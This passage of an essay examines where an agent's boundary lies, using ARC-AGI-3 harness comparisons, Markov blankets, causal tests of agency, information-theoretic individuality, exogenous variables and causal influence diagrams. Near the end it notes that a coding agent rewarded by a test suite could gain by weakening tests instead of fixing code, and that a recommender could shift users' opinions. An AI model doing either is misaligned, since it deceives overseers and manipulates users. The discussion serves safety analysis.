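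Suppose the agent in the earlier problem sees whether the state is A or B but has to wait before going left or right, and has no memory. It earns 0.5 on average. If we give it a notebook, deducting 0.1 for writing a note, it can write down the state, read the note and choose correctly, for a total of 0.9. That total is the same whether the modeller calls the notebook part of the agent's memory or an object in its environment. The label does affect what people predict about the same agent elsewhere. Someone who credits the agent alone with the 0.9 will expect it to earn that much without the notebook, when it will actually earn 0.5.

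Writing the note brought no direct gain, and in fact incurred a loss. Harutyunyan and colleagues are interested in actions of this kind, which the cognitive scientist David Kirsh called spatial. A cook who lays out the ingredients before starting makes the cooking easier, though nothing has been cooked yet. Kirsh and Paul Maglio found a similar habit in expert Tetris players, who rotate falling pieces on the screen more than they need to, even though they could rotate them in their heads.

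Harutyunyan and colleagues argue that the pursuit of later reward does not explain how an agent comes to do things like tidying its workspace, although most reinforcement learning researchers would say that it does. They accept that tidying may well increase reward. But the benefit arrives late, and a learner that assumes its state has the Markov property will treat much of it as noise, though it might still discover tidying by luck and repetition. They propose that agents also need a drive towards "coherence", by which they mean a good fit between the agent and its surroundings.

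To express this, they start from a common way of computing a value, in which features φ describe how the environment appears and weights w record what the agent makes of them. In the simplest case the value is the product of the two. They propose replacing both with complex numbers, which have a size and an angle. The product is then

w\*φ = |w||φ| (cos θ + i sin θ),

where w\* is w with its angle reversed and θ is the difference between the two angles. If the sizes are 2 and 3 and the angles agree, the product is 6. If the angles are 60 degrees apart, the real part is only 3, and an imaginary part of about 5.2 records the misfit. An agent that tidies its desk, or learns to see the desk differently, could bring the angles together and raise the real value from 3 to 6 without receiving any reward.

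Harutyunyan and colleagues argue that this makes the dispute about constitution irrelevant, because an address can be in the notebook (φ) or in memory (w) and contribute equally to the fit. Adams and Aizawa probably wouldn't accept that argument, since two things can contribute equally to a total without being parts of the same mind. The proposal also doesn't yet include a learning algorithm, an experiment, or a way to find the angle of a real notebook. Its case against ordinary reward is weaker than it looks, because the agent in the small example has a good reason to write its note once it can connect the note with the 0.9. The strongest part of that case is that the connection is hard to learn when the notes and the rewards are far apart.

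### The same model in two harnesses

With language models, this old argument now arises in the testing of commercial products. A model does not store its own earlier output, and the harness determines which parts of that output the model receives at the next step. In September 2026 the ARC Prize foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses and got very different scores.

The test, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by making moves. ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public before launch, and people can solve all of them. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's best score on the semi-private games as 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent in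 the Provider Adapter harness.

Both harnesses gave the same model the same games, but they preserved different things between moves. In the Standard harness, the model writes visible notes and chooses which of them to carry forward. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning, which outsiders can't read. When the conversation grows long, it also replaces the older part with a compressed version, which is called compaction.

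The two famous figures also come from different settings for how much reasoning the model does before it acts. The full results allow a fairer comparison:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points |
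| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points |

At equal effort, the model scores at least 35.9 points higher in the Provider Adapter than in the Standard harness. Effort greatly affects scores in the Standard harness but has little effect in the Provider Adapter, whose lowest score is 34 points above the best Standard one. Surprisingly, the model scored twice as high in the Standard harness with no reasoning as with a little. Perhaps a model that does no private reasoning puts everything into its visible notes and so loses less, but this is a guess, and the difference could also be due to chance.

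Before Astra came out, OpenAI had complained about this kind of loss in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which examined an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in the official harness of the time. After every move, that harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only a record of moves with brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest messages. The model therefore had to work out the game again at each move, with less and less of the history available. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, with about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but later results from ARC Prize are consistent with its finding.

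This resembles Jiang's shrinking routine, because in both cases software between the world and the model discards information. But ARC Prize changed the machine, whereas Jiang changed only where the line between agent and environment was drawn. If the agent is the model, ARC Prize put one agent in two environments, and if the agent is the model together with its harness, it tested two agents on the same games. The scores are the same under both descriptions, as they should be, and only the explanation differs.

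The other difference is the best possible score. In Jiang's problem, an agent that can't tell A from B can never average more than 0.5. ARC Prize maintains that the Standard harness provides all the information a player needs to solve each game, so a good enough note-taker could in principle get everything right. Like Otto, the model has to write down what it will need. Astra was fairly good at this, though it lost some of its points because of what its notes left out. It invented a terse shorthand to record, for instance, the turn, its position on the grid, whether it was carrying anything and which way it was facing.

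### Which score to use

Whether those lost points should count against the model depends on what the score is for. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies through the same minimal interface, and expects a future AI with fully general abilities to be able to solve the games that way. It uses the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it. The 62.7 per cent is therefore the right score for a researcher comparing Astra with Sol, while the 99.9 per cent is more useful to a developer who plans to build a product on OpenAI's own interface.

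OpenAI would object to the Standard harness even as a means of comparison. It trains and deploys its models to keep their private reasoning, so removing that reasoning tests them in conditions they weren't made for. A shared interface may also handicap one company's model more than another's. The human baseline also supports OpenAI's case for the Provider Adapter, because the people who set it could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, as the model can with the adapter.

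The Provider Adapter makes models harder to compare, because each company will bring its own features and these may cause a difference in scores. The near-perfect scores are another problem, since a test can't rank systems that all get almost everything right. Scores under the Standard harness are still somewhat spread out. Researchers can also read its notes to see what the model carried forward, which they can't do with private reasoning. ARC Prize now reports both conditions, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* defines them separately. This seems the right policy, provided that readers treat the two sets of scores separately.

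OpenAI announced Astra with the 99.9 per cent figure, and many reports at first compared it with Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from a different harness, the Standard one. The technology site TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had made this comparison itself. On the Standard harness, the increase is from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still enormous. ARC Prize also found that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, but it measured this in the Provider Adapter, so the finding applies to the model with its reasoning preserved.

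Other developers have since built harnesses that raised the scores of other models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored about 30 per cent in ARC Prize's own test. TNW reports that it cleared every level with a harness from Nvidia, and Strands Agents claims it scored 99.95 per cent with the company's open-source harness. These developers may not have used the same games as ARC Prize, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

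*100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reports that a system using GPT-5.6 completed all 183 levels of the public games and left manuals, which Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash then used to score 96.42. This case is closer to Otto's notebook, except that another system wrote the notes. If the manuals count as part of the agent, the agent is an excellent player. If they belong to its environment, the agent is Flash alone, a model that can follow good instructions. That ability is useful, but it is not what ARC Prize set out to measure with games that come without instructions.

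In a third harness, PRO-LONG, ARC Prize let Astra run code, and it built a set of tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote four programs to find routes, handle combat, predict the patrols, and check its predictions against what happened. These programs are a software version of Kirsh's tidy workspace. Like the coding agent's search script, they belong to the agent by Sutton and Barto's rule, while the sandbox that runs them belongs to the environment. ARC Prize treats the result as the joint performance of the model and its tools, and doesn't compare it directly with the results of the human testers, who had no such tools.

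Astra's scores can't be divided into fixed contributions from the model and the harness, because the same change of harness adds 35.9 points at maximum effort and 80.5 at low effort. A company choosing a model for its billing repairs can't rely on either published score if it plans to use its own harness, which may preserve more than the Standard one and less than the Provider Adapter. It will have to test the candidates in the harness it means to use.

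## Can the boundary be discovered rather than chosen?

ARC Prize and OpenAI could each defend a different harness because they wanted the score for different purposes. Some researchers hope to avoid such disputes by finding the boundary in the system itself, as a biologist finds a cell's membrane with a microscope. One group looks for it in the statistics of the system's parts. Another changes the effects of a system's actions and watches whether the system adapts. A third measures how well a system preserves information about its own past.

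### The blankets of a burglar alarm

The statistical approach uses Markov blankets, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1988 to simplify calculations with many uncertain quantities. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes what is inside it statistically independent of what is outside:

p(inside, outside | blanket) = p(inside | blanket) × p(outside | blanket)

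The upright bar means "given". If we know the blanket, learning about the outside tells us nothing more about the inside.

Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, explain the idea with a version of Pearl's burglar alarm. A burglar or a neighbour's cat can cause movement in a house, and either movement or a power surge can set off the alarm. Two neighbours, Gloria and John, may phone the owner when they hear it, but John has tinnitus and sometimes phones when the alarm is silent. The arrows show what directly affects what:

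- burglar, cat → movement
- movement, power surge → alarm
- alarm → Gloria phones
- alarm, tinnitus → John phones

Suppose the alarm rings on 10 per cent of evenings. Gloria phones on 90 per cent of those evenings and never on others. John phones on 70 per cent of evenings when the alarm rings and 10 per cent when it doesn't. He therefore phones on 16 per cent of all evenings, but on 70 per cent of those when Gloria phones. Once the owner knows that the alarm is ringing, the chance that John will phone is 70 per cent whether or not Gloria does, so the chance of both calls is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The alarm is therefore the Markov blanket of Gloria's call.

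In a graph like this, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. The blanket of movement is the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge. The surge is included, even though it neither causes movement nor results from it, because it can also set off the alarm. If the alarm is ringing and there was no surge, something probably moved.

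The blanket depends on which variables the modeller includes. Here is what happens to the burglar's blanket when we redraw the graph:

| Model | Burglar's Markov blanket |
|---|---|
| As above | Movement, cat |
| Adds a door that the burglar has to open | Door |
| Leaves out movement, so that burglar and cat affect the alarm directly | Alarm, cat, power surge |
| Merges movement and surge into "something trips the sensor" | Tripped sensor, cat |

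The house is the same in all four models, and all four can be accurate. Including the door in the model removes the cat from the Markov blanket, and leaving out movement adds the power surge to it.

### From a tool to a border

A Markov blanket still looks like a promising way to find an agent. If a language model learns about the world only through the text it receives, and affects the world only through the text it writes, then the complete record of that text separates the model from the world. The neuroscientist Karl Friston made Markov blankets central to his free energy principle, which describes living things as systems that persist by reducing free energy, roughly a measure of how badly their expectations fit what they sense. He divides the blanket into sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. Other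 researchers have used Markov blankets to mark the boundaries of cells, minds, societies and the Earth's climate system.

Much of this work goes back to a simulation Friston published in 2013. Particles moved through a thick fluid and affected their neighbours by short-range forces, some of them electrochemical. When the simulation ended, Friston recorded which particles affected which others electrochemically, and took the eight most densely connected as the inside. He then used the rule above to find their blanket. The blanket particles turned out to surround the eight, much as a membrane surrounds a cell.

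Bruineberg and colleagues don't find this surprising, since the particles were crowded together and affected only their neighbours. They also point out that Friston had to make several choices before the blanket appeared. He counted electrochemical influences but ignored mechanical ones, and a different threshold for what counts as a connection would have produced a different network. His choice of eight particles for the inside was also largely arbitrary.

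The main complaint in "The Emperor's New Markov Blankets" is that the term "Markov blanket" is used for two different ideas. The paper calls a blanket in a scientist's model a Pearl blanket, and a blanket that is supposed to be a real border in the world a Friston blanket. A Pearl blanket is like a contour line, which helps people read a map but isn't on the mountain. Pearl blankets are useful in calculations, but that is no evidence that they coincide with the edges of organisms.

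The knee-jerk reflex shows how a Markov blanket can differ from an agent's boundary. A doctor's hammer can activate the spinal neurons that make a leg kick, and so can a command from the patient's brain. Because the hammer and the command share an effect, the hammer belongs to the command's Markov blanket. Anyone who treats this blanket as the patient's boundary must then count the hammer as part of the patient's interface with the world. The same problem arises when a colleague edits a file that the coding agent is also editing. The colleague's edits join the blanket of the agent's commands, though few people would call them part of the agent or its interface.

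A more detailed model might remove the hammer, since it strikes a tendon and affects the spine only indirectly. But adding detail raises the question of where to stop. Bruineberg and colleagues cite the philosopher Michael Anderson, who observed that there is always some cause closer to the brain than the world next to the retina, down to the chemicals at the nearest synapse. For the coding agent, the model's outermost input might be the text on a terminal, the bytes that reach the harness, or the numbers that software converts the text into.

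Counting only the blankets of systems that minimize free energy as real borders would include too much. Bruineberg and colleagues note that researchers have described a Watt governor, the spinning device that regulates a steam engine's speed, as minimizing free energy. Anyone who uses free energy minimization to identify minds must either call the governor a mind or add another condition, which would then account for most of the distinction between minds and other systems.

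### One object or two?

Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, replies that Pearl and Friston blankets are the same mathematical object in different settings. He compares them to the number 1, which has no other number between it and 2 in the whole numbers but infinitely many in the real numbers. Likewise, a blanket may have different properties in a fixed graph and in a changing physical system without being a different kind of thing. He also denies that the free energy principle makes claims about what ultimately exists. In his view, scientists use it to build models of boundaries, and these models are useful fictions that they can test against evidence and improve.

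This answers the accusation that Friston changed the mathematics without saying so. It does little to help people who wanted to discover a boundary, because Bruineberg and colleagues were already willing to accept a useful model of one. But Ramstead is right that a useful model can still be corrected. If two models of a cell's boundary predict different effects from adding salt to the dish, an experiment can test them.

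Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) argue in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* that there are intermediate positions between treating a blanket as a convenient tool and treating it as a real border. A biologist might start with a blanket that merely helps organize data, then make increasingly specific claims about the cell by adding the chemical processes that build its membrane. The blanket would then describe a mechanism, and the biologist could find that the cell lacks it. This seems a fair account of how science often works, but the biologist finds the mechanism by studying membranes, so Bruineberg and colleagues could still ask how much the blanket contributed.

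Suzuki, Miyahara and Miyazono, in a commentary on the article by Bruineberg and colleagues, argue that the theory itself has this gap. Cells make their membranes, and Otto had to develop the habit of carrying and consulting his notebook before it could plausibly count as part of his mind. Friston's account starts with a blanket and describes what a system does within it, so it leaves out how the system came to have that boundary.

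Another reply is that nobody should expect a general theory of agents to produce a single boundary, and that the extra assumptions needed to select one may be justified. A company can be an agent when it signs a contract, and so can the employee who negotiated it. A theory that had to choose between them would be worse. This reply gives up on finding a single boundary, but several could still be discovered. It also challenges the assumption that a boundary has to be unique to be real.

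### Agents that move

Another difficulty is that agents move. Sam Eisenstat, who works on the theory of agents, argued that no Markov blanket can follow an agent whose path depends on what it encounters. For example, a graph might have a variable for each place at each moment, and a worm might crawl left if it smells food there and right if it doesn't. A blanket is a fixed set of variables, so one that encloses only the places on the left leaves out the worm when it goes right, while one that encloses both sides also includes a lot of soil. A coding agent poses the same problem if its harness starts each job on whichever machine is free.

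Finding out where the worm went doesn't help, because a blanket depends on all the probabilities in the model, and so on every path the worm might have taken. The modeller could instead include a variable for the worm's state, wherever the worm is. But then the modeller has already singled out the worm and no longer needs a blanket to find it.

Abram Demski, co-author of *Embedded Agency*, endorsed this argument but later withdrew his endorsement. He had assumed that a blanket must be made of variables from the original causal graph. But a modeller can define new variables in terms of the old ones, such as "the temperature of the worm's skin", which has a value wherever the skin is. The modeller can know that these variables form a blanket without knowing where the worm is. The argument therefore rules out only blankets made from a fixed set of places. However, variables defined this freely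 may not fit neatly into a causal graph, and in that case we can no longer tell from them which parts of the blanket are inputs and which are outputs. The modeller also needs a way to identify the skin.

Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, try to find moving blankets automatically. They divide a system into an outside s, a boundary b and an inside z, which change according to

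ds/dt = f(s, b) + noise

db/dt = g(s, b, z) + noise

dz/dt = h(b, z) + noise

The inside and outside affect each other only through the boundary. If we know everything the boundary did, we can treat it as an external input to two separate systems. The inside and outside are therefore independent given the boundary's whole history, but usually not given only its current state. Suppose the coding agent read a customer's address an hour ago, copied it into its notes and cleared the screen. Its notes and the customer's file now match, and we can explain why from the full record of the screen, but not from what it shows now.

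Beck and Ramstead's program receives measurements of many small parts and labels each part as outside, boundary or inside at each moment. It assumes that a few hidden quantities summarize each region, and that a part's label determines which region's quantities drive it. Labels can change over time, but a part can't go from inside to outside without passing through the boundary. The program repeatedly adjusts the labels and the hidden quantities to fit the measurements.

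This flexibility matters for something like a flame, whose material keeps changing as it burns along a fuse, so that no fixed set of particles is the flame. Beck and Ramstead place the flame's boundary at the point between burned and unburned material and let that point move, although critics had concluded that a flame can't have a Markov blanket. Beck and Ramstead report that their program correctly labelled the parts of a burning fuse, a simulated cell and a Newton's cradle (the desk toy with swinging steel balls).

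But allowing blankets to move also makes them far too common. Every small part has a blanket at every moment, and so does any stretch of fuse, burning or not. At a single moment, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways to give each of ten parts one of three labels, and about 3.5 billion ways for twenty parts. Beck and Ramstead therefore add Occam's razor, a preference for simpler explanations, and look for the labels that make the behaviour of the whole system as simple as possible. This favours a travelling flame over an arbitrary stretch of fuse, because a few numbers describe most of what the flame does.

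Beck and Ramstead say that their method removes the need for a user to impose an arbitrary boundary. The user no longer has to choose the individual labels, which is an advance over Friston's choice of eight particles. But the user still decides what to measure and what sort of simple description to look for, and Beck and Ramstead want the results to agree largely with human intuition about objects. Their method also looks for objects in general, including flames, which most people wouldn't say act.

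### Changing what actions do

Finding out whether something acts may require more than watching it. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022), another commentary on the dispute about Markov blankets, distinguishes what one can infer by observing from what one can infer by intervening. Someone who intervenes also needs an idea of where she ends, so she can tell which changes she caused. Yon and Corlett, in a commentary published alongside Bruineberg and colleagues' paper, suggest that people and animals learn where they end by trying things and seeing what follows. The two admit that the evidence is tentative, since behaviour that looks like a deliberate test may just be noise. If they are right, the agent also draws a boundary of its own, and may get it wrong.

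An outside observer can intervene as well. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2023) proposes that an agent is a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world in a different way. For example, a thermostat and a person might each keep a room at 20 degrees by switching a heater on and off. If someone secretly replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat switches the cooler on when the room falls to 17 degrees and leaves it on, so the room gets even colder. The person soon notices and switches it off. Only the person passes the test, although the two had behaved alike before the heater was replaced.

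Applying this idea requires separating a variable's value from the mechanism that sets it. The position of the switch is a value. The person's rule for choosing that position is a mechanism, and so is the process by which the switch affects the temperature. The test is to change how the switch affects the temperature and see whether the person's rule changes as well.

A similar intervention can separate goals from means. The person may care about the room's temperature only because it affects her electricity bill. In that case, once her landlord introduces a flat rate, she no longer has a reason to respond when the switch starts to affect the temperature differently. If she still responds, she probably cares about the temperature itself. The causal test can therefore provide evidence about what a system wants as well as whether it is an agent, which Markov blankets alone can't do.

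The result still depends on which variables the model includes. Suppose we make the switch work a cooler before anybody has designed the thermostat. The engineers would know this and wire the thermostat the other way round. If the model leaves the engineers out, the thermostat's rule appears to adapt to the effects of its actions, so the thermostat passes the test. If the model represents the engineers' decision separately, the engineers adapt and the thermostat is just their product. The same question arises for a language model whose habits come partly from training. It may adapt to a changed command by reading the results during a run, or only after its developer retrains it.

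Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* quotes them as saying that finding an agent in a causal model is "relative to a frame", meaning a choice of variables. But once somebody has specified the variables, the change and the time allowed for adapting, the thermostat can still fail their test, and describing it differently won't make it switch the cooler off.

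### Information that lasts

Interventions are hard to carry out on a forest or a species. In *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2020), David Krakauer and colleagues rely instead on how a system changes over time. They propose that an individual is a collection of parts that carries information from its past into its future. The parts don't have to be enclosed by a membrane or next to each other, so an ant colony or a culture could count as an individual, just as an animal could.

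Mutual information, written I(X; Y), measures how much knowing X reduces our uncertainty about Y. One bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. If Sₜ is the state of a candidate individual and Eₜ the state of its surroundings, the information that both together give about the candidate's next state is

I(Sₜ, Eₜ; Sₜ₊₁) = I(Sₜ; Sₜ₊₁) + I(Eₜ; Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ).

The first term on the right measures how much information the candidate's own state gives about its future. The second measures how much the surroundings add. We can also measure how much the candidate's state adds once we know the surroundings, which is I(Sₜ; Sₜ₊₁ | Eₜ). These measures can give different results, as three simple objects show. The first is a note reading either "yes" or "no" in a locked drawer. The second is the shadow of a signpost that points permanently left or right. The third is a lamp with a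 button that toggles it on and off. Somebody presses the button at random, in half of all minutes.

| Object | Information from its own present state | The same, if we already know the surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Note in a drawer | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Shadow of a signpost | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Lamp with a button | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The signpost preserves all the information that its shadow seems to preserve. Anyone who knows whether the lamp's button was pressed can work out the lamp's next state from its present one. Without that knowledge, the lamp seems to preserve nothing, because after a minute it is equally likely to be on or off. Krakauer and colleagues therefore distinguish organismal, colonial and driven forms of individuality, which differ in how much they depend on the environment and on inherited information.

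The approach usefully treats individuality as a matter of degree, and it can find individuals nobody had thought to look for. But it needs some way to choose among candidates. Adding variables to a candidate can never reduce I(Sₜ; Sₜ₊₁), so if we look for the highest value, the whole world will score at least as high as anything in it. A hard disk will also score very high, since its purpose is to preserve information. If we applied the measure to the coding agent's machine, we might learn more about where it stores data than about where it makes decisions.

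The time step matters too. If we check the lamp every second rather than every minute, its present state gives us about 0.93 bits of information about its next state, because people seldom press the button in a given second. The shorter time step doesn't make the lamp more of an individual. As with Simon's two rooms, whether something looks like a separate thing depends on how far ahead we look.

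### Relative but not arbitrary

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* argues that this kind of dependence can't be avoided. It starts from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's 2009 definition of agency, under which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. The paper argues that we can't decide whether a system has any of these properties without a reference frame, the set of prior choices against which we judge whether it is an agent.

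The argument about boundaries relies on cases like Jiang's shrinking routine, and the argument about the source of action relies on Kenton and colleagues' choice of variables. Goals are a problem because it is too easy to find them. A broken thermostat that always gives the setting 20 can be said to have the goal of giving the setting 20, and a rock can be said to want to roll downhill. Reinforcement learning has a mathematical version of this problem. If the reward is always zero, every policy has a return of

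0 + γ × 0 + γ² × 0 + … = 0,

so every policy is optimal. Whatever a system does, an observer can therefore describe it as perfectly pursuing a reward of zero. To exclude such empty goals, the observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for goals that help to explain the behaviour.

Adaptation is also ambiguous because it depends on which changes we decide to count. Suppose a robot stops at red lights and goes at green ones. It adapts in the sense that its behaviour changes with the light, but not in the sense of changing the rule it follows.

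The paper calls these choices "arbitrary", which is stronger than saying that the answer depends on them. An answer can depend on a choice even when some choices are better than others. A passenger who walks forward at 5 kilometres an hour in a train moving at 100 has a speed of 5 relative to the train and 105 relative to the platform. Her speed depends on the reference frame, but someone who says that she is moving at 60 relative to the platform is wrong. If we want to know how soon she will reach the dining car, we also have a good reason to use the train as the reference frame.

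The analogy is imperfect because physics has a rule for converting speeds between frames, while nobody has a general rule for converting judgements about agency. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* offers a philosophical argument and leaves a precise definition of frames and a formal proof to later work. It also leaves open which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, but mentions Daniel Dennett's proposal to treat something as an agent when doing so helps predict or explain it. If such a principle is sound, there is a reason for the choice of frame, so the choice isn't arbitrary in the ordinary sense.

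Dennett's principle already lets us separate some good frames from bad ones. If we say that a working thermostat aims to keep the room at 20 degrees, we can predict that it will switch the heater on when someone opens a window in winter. If we say that the broken one aims to give the setting 20, we learn nothing new. An engineer can also describe the working thermostat as a strip of metal that bends with temperature, and she will need that description when it jams. Her purpose gives her a reason to prefer one accurate description to another.

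The four arguments also differ in strength. Including Bohr's stick with the person who holds it may change what "the agent" refers to, just as weighing the two together changes the number on the scale without making weight arbitrary. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* anticipates this response and says that its case doesn't rest on boundaries alone. The argument about the source of action needs only some cases in which two plausible sets of variables give opposite answers. In other cases, every plausible set may give the same answer, and then the choice between them makes no practical difference.

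Engineers choose which variables to examine, but the data can also show that a boundary they chose is wrong. Suppose they treat the complete record of text as the Markov blanket between the coding agent's model and everything else. They run the agent many times with identical records while varying the contents of a colleague's private folder. If the model's next command still tends to match the folder's contents, the record isn't a blanket, and some route they didn't include connects the folder to the model.

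## Which tests show whether something can be left out?

The experiment with the colleague's folder can reveal a missing route only because somebody thought to change that folder. Modellers would like a more systematic method, since even a small company has thousands of files, services and people that might matter. Several formal tests can help, but they check for different things. Something the agent can't influence may still determine what it should do, and the agent's actions may harm something without the records showing it.

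### What the agent cannot change

Rain falls on a reservoir whatever the dam's operator does. A variable like this, which the agent's actions don't influence, is exogenous. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, give a precise condition. Split the state into e, the part that may be exogenous, and s, everything else. Then e is exogenous if

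P(s′, e′ | s, e, a) = P(e′ | e) × P(s′ | s, e, a).

The first factor on the right contains neither the action a nor s, so the agent can't change e, either directly or by changing s. But the second factor contains e, so e may still affect everything else.

The reservoir shows why this matters. Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, model it with a water level l, a net inflow q and a release a, so that the next level is

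l′ = l + q − a.

Suppose the reservoir can hold 110 units and now contains 100. If 10 units are about to flow in, the operator need not release anything, but if 40 are coming, she has to release at least 30. She can't control the inflow, but it determines what she should do. In the notation of *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026), the exogenous input likewise develops by itself but enters the next state, the reward and the policy.

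A modeller can safely drop e altogether only if it affects neither s nor the reward. Dietterich and colleagues prove a useful result for a less demanding case, in which the reward is the sum of a part that depends only on e and a part that the agent can affect. The best achievable value then splits in the same way:

V(s, e) = V₁(e) + V₂(s, e).

No policy can change V₁, so a policy that is best for V₂ is best for the whole. Suppose two routes to work take 20 and 30 minutes, and rain adds 15 minutes to both. The first route is still 10 minutes faster, so a program learning to choose routes can ignore the rain. If an accident adds 15 minutes to the first route only, that route takes 35 minutes and the second is faster. The rain and the accident are both exogenous, but only the accident changes which route is best. The rain still matters to a passenger who wants to know whether she will be late.

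Removing the exogenous part of the reward, which the agent can't control, can make learning faster. Dietterich and colleagues tried this on a simulated mobile phone network built from five days of data on 105 cells. The agent adjusted the signal level at which phones may switch to another frequency band, and its reward fell as more users suffered from low bandwidth. The number of such users depends heavily on how many people are using their phones. With the exogenous part removed, the agent finished improving after 165 steps. An agent that learned from the full reward had made 73 per cent of the improvement by then and needed another 90 steps for the rest.

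Removing the exogenous part of the return doesn't always help. If that part tends to be high when the rest is low, the two partly cancel, and the total can vary less than the rest alone. The theory predicts a benefit only if the variance of the exogenous part is more than −2 times its covariance with the rest. Dietterich and colleagues built a case in which the variance was 0.235 and −2 times the covariance was 0.388, and a program given the correct split did learn more slowly.

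Maran and colleagues show how much a correct split can help when the learner also knows exactly how its actions affect the controllable part. A dam operator who has recorded a month of inflows can then calculate how any schedule of releases would have turned out, without trying it. With 100 water levels and 10 possible releases, the main term in the guarantee on losses during learning shrinks by a factor of √(100 × 10), or about 32. Some of this gain comes from assuming that the operator already knows how releases change the water level. The guarantee still depends on the number of weather conditions, and Maran and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this dependence. In this setting, the exogenous variable is the main thing to learn about, so it would be the worst one to leave out.

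The condition can also be slightly false. Net inflow includes evaporation, which depends on the surface area of the water. In a reservoir with sloping banks, a release lowers the level, which shrinks the surface and changes the next day's net inflow. Maran and colleagues point out that their assumption holds if the walls are nearly vertical and evaporation is small compared with the rivers. Their other main example is a small investor, whose trades don't move the share price, but a pension fund selling a million shares could not assume this. Likewise, one coding agent that downloads packages has no noticeable effect on the public registry, but ten thousand of them might slow it down.

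When nobody knows which variables are exogenous, a program can look for them in recorded data. Dietterich and colleagues search for combinations of variables whose next values have almost no correlation with the action or the rest of the state, once their own present values are known. But correlation can miss an influence. Suppose a robot arm stirs up dust whenever it moves left (−1) or right (+1), but not when it stays still (0). If all three actions are equally common, direction and dust have zero correlation, although the arm causes all the dust. The data must also include the actions that matter. If the coding agent never tried to upload a package, its records will contain no sign that it can affect the registry's contents. Dietterich and colleagues leave open how an agent should explore to collect the right data.

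### What the agent has a reason to change

The engineers may also want to know which parts of its surroundings an agent would benefit from changing. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use causal influence diagrams for this. These are graphs like the one for the burglar alarm, with special nodes for the agent's decision and for its utility, the quantity it tries to maximize. Suppose the coding agent's utility is the verdict of the test suite. Part of its diagram might be:

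- edits → billing code → verdict
- edits → test files → verdict
- edits → billing code → customers' charges

Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can have an incentive to control something only if that thing is on a directed path from the agent's decision to its utility. The billing code is on such a path, as it should be. The test files are too, so the agent might gain by weakening a test instead of fixing the fault. The engineers can remove the path through the test files by making them read-only.

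Everitt and colleagues give the example of a program that recommends posts and receives utility from clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence later clicks, so the program may gain by changing them. The researchers suggest rewarding it for the clicks that a separate model of the original user predicts. Opinions are then no longer on a path to the utility, provided the model's predictions don't reflect how earlier posts have changed the user.

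If there is no path, the agent has no incentive, whatever the numbers are. A path shows only that some set of numbers would give the agent an incentive, and Everitt and colleagues say that their method can't show how strong it is. The result also applies to agents that choose optimally. A badly trained agent might delete a test file by accident, or leave it alone because it hasn't noticed that it could gain by changing it.

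Customers' charges are not on a path to the verdict, so the agent has no incentive to control them. But its edits still change the charges, and customers care about that. An engineer who kept only the elements on paths to the utility would leave out the customers, whom the repair was meant to help. For questions about harm, she should also follow the arrows from the decision to anything important, even if they don't lead to the agent's reward.

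A matching test applies to what the agent observes. The agent can do without an observation if, given its decision and its other observations, that observation provides no further information about the utility. In another of Everitt and colleagues' examples, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. They assume that school affects grades but gender doesn't, so the predictor can do without gender. They also assume that race affects which school a student attends. The best predictions will then respond to race even if race is not an input, so leaving something out of the inputs doesn't necessarily keep it from affecting the output. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020) treats this kind of response separately from control, and criticizes an earlier definition for including things that the agent could not feasibly bring about.

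All these results depend on the diagram having the right arrows. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) limits control incentives to what the agent can influence "within the model". If the engineers forget that the agent can write to the test files, their diagram will show no incentive to weaken the tests, even though the proof is correct.

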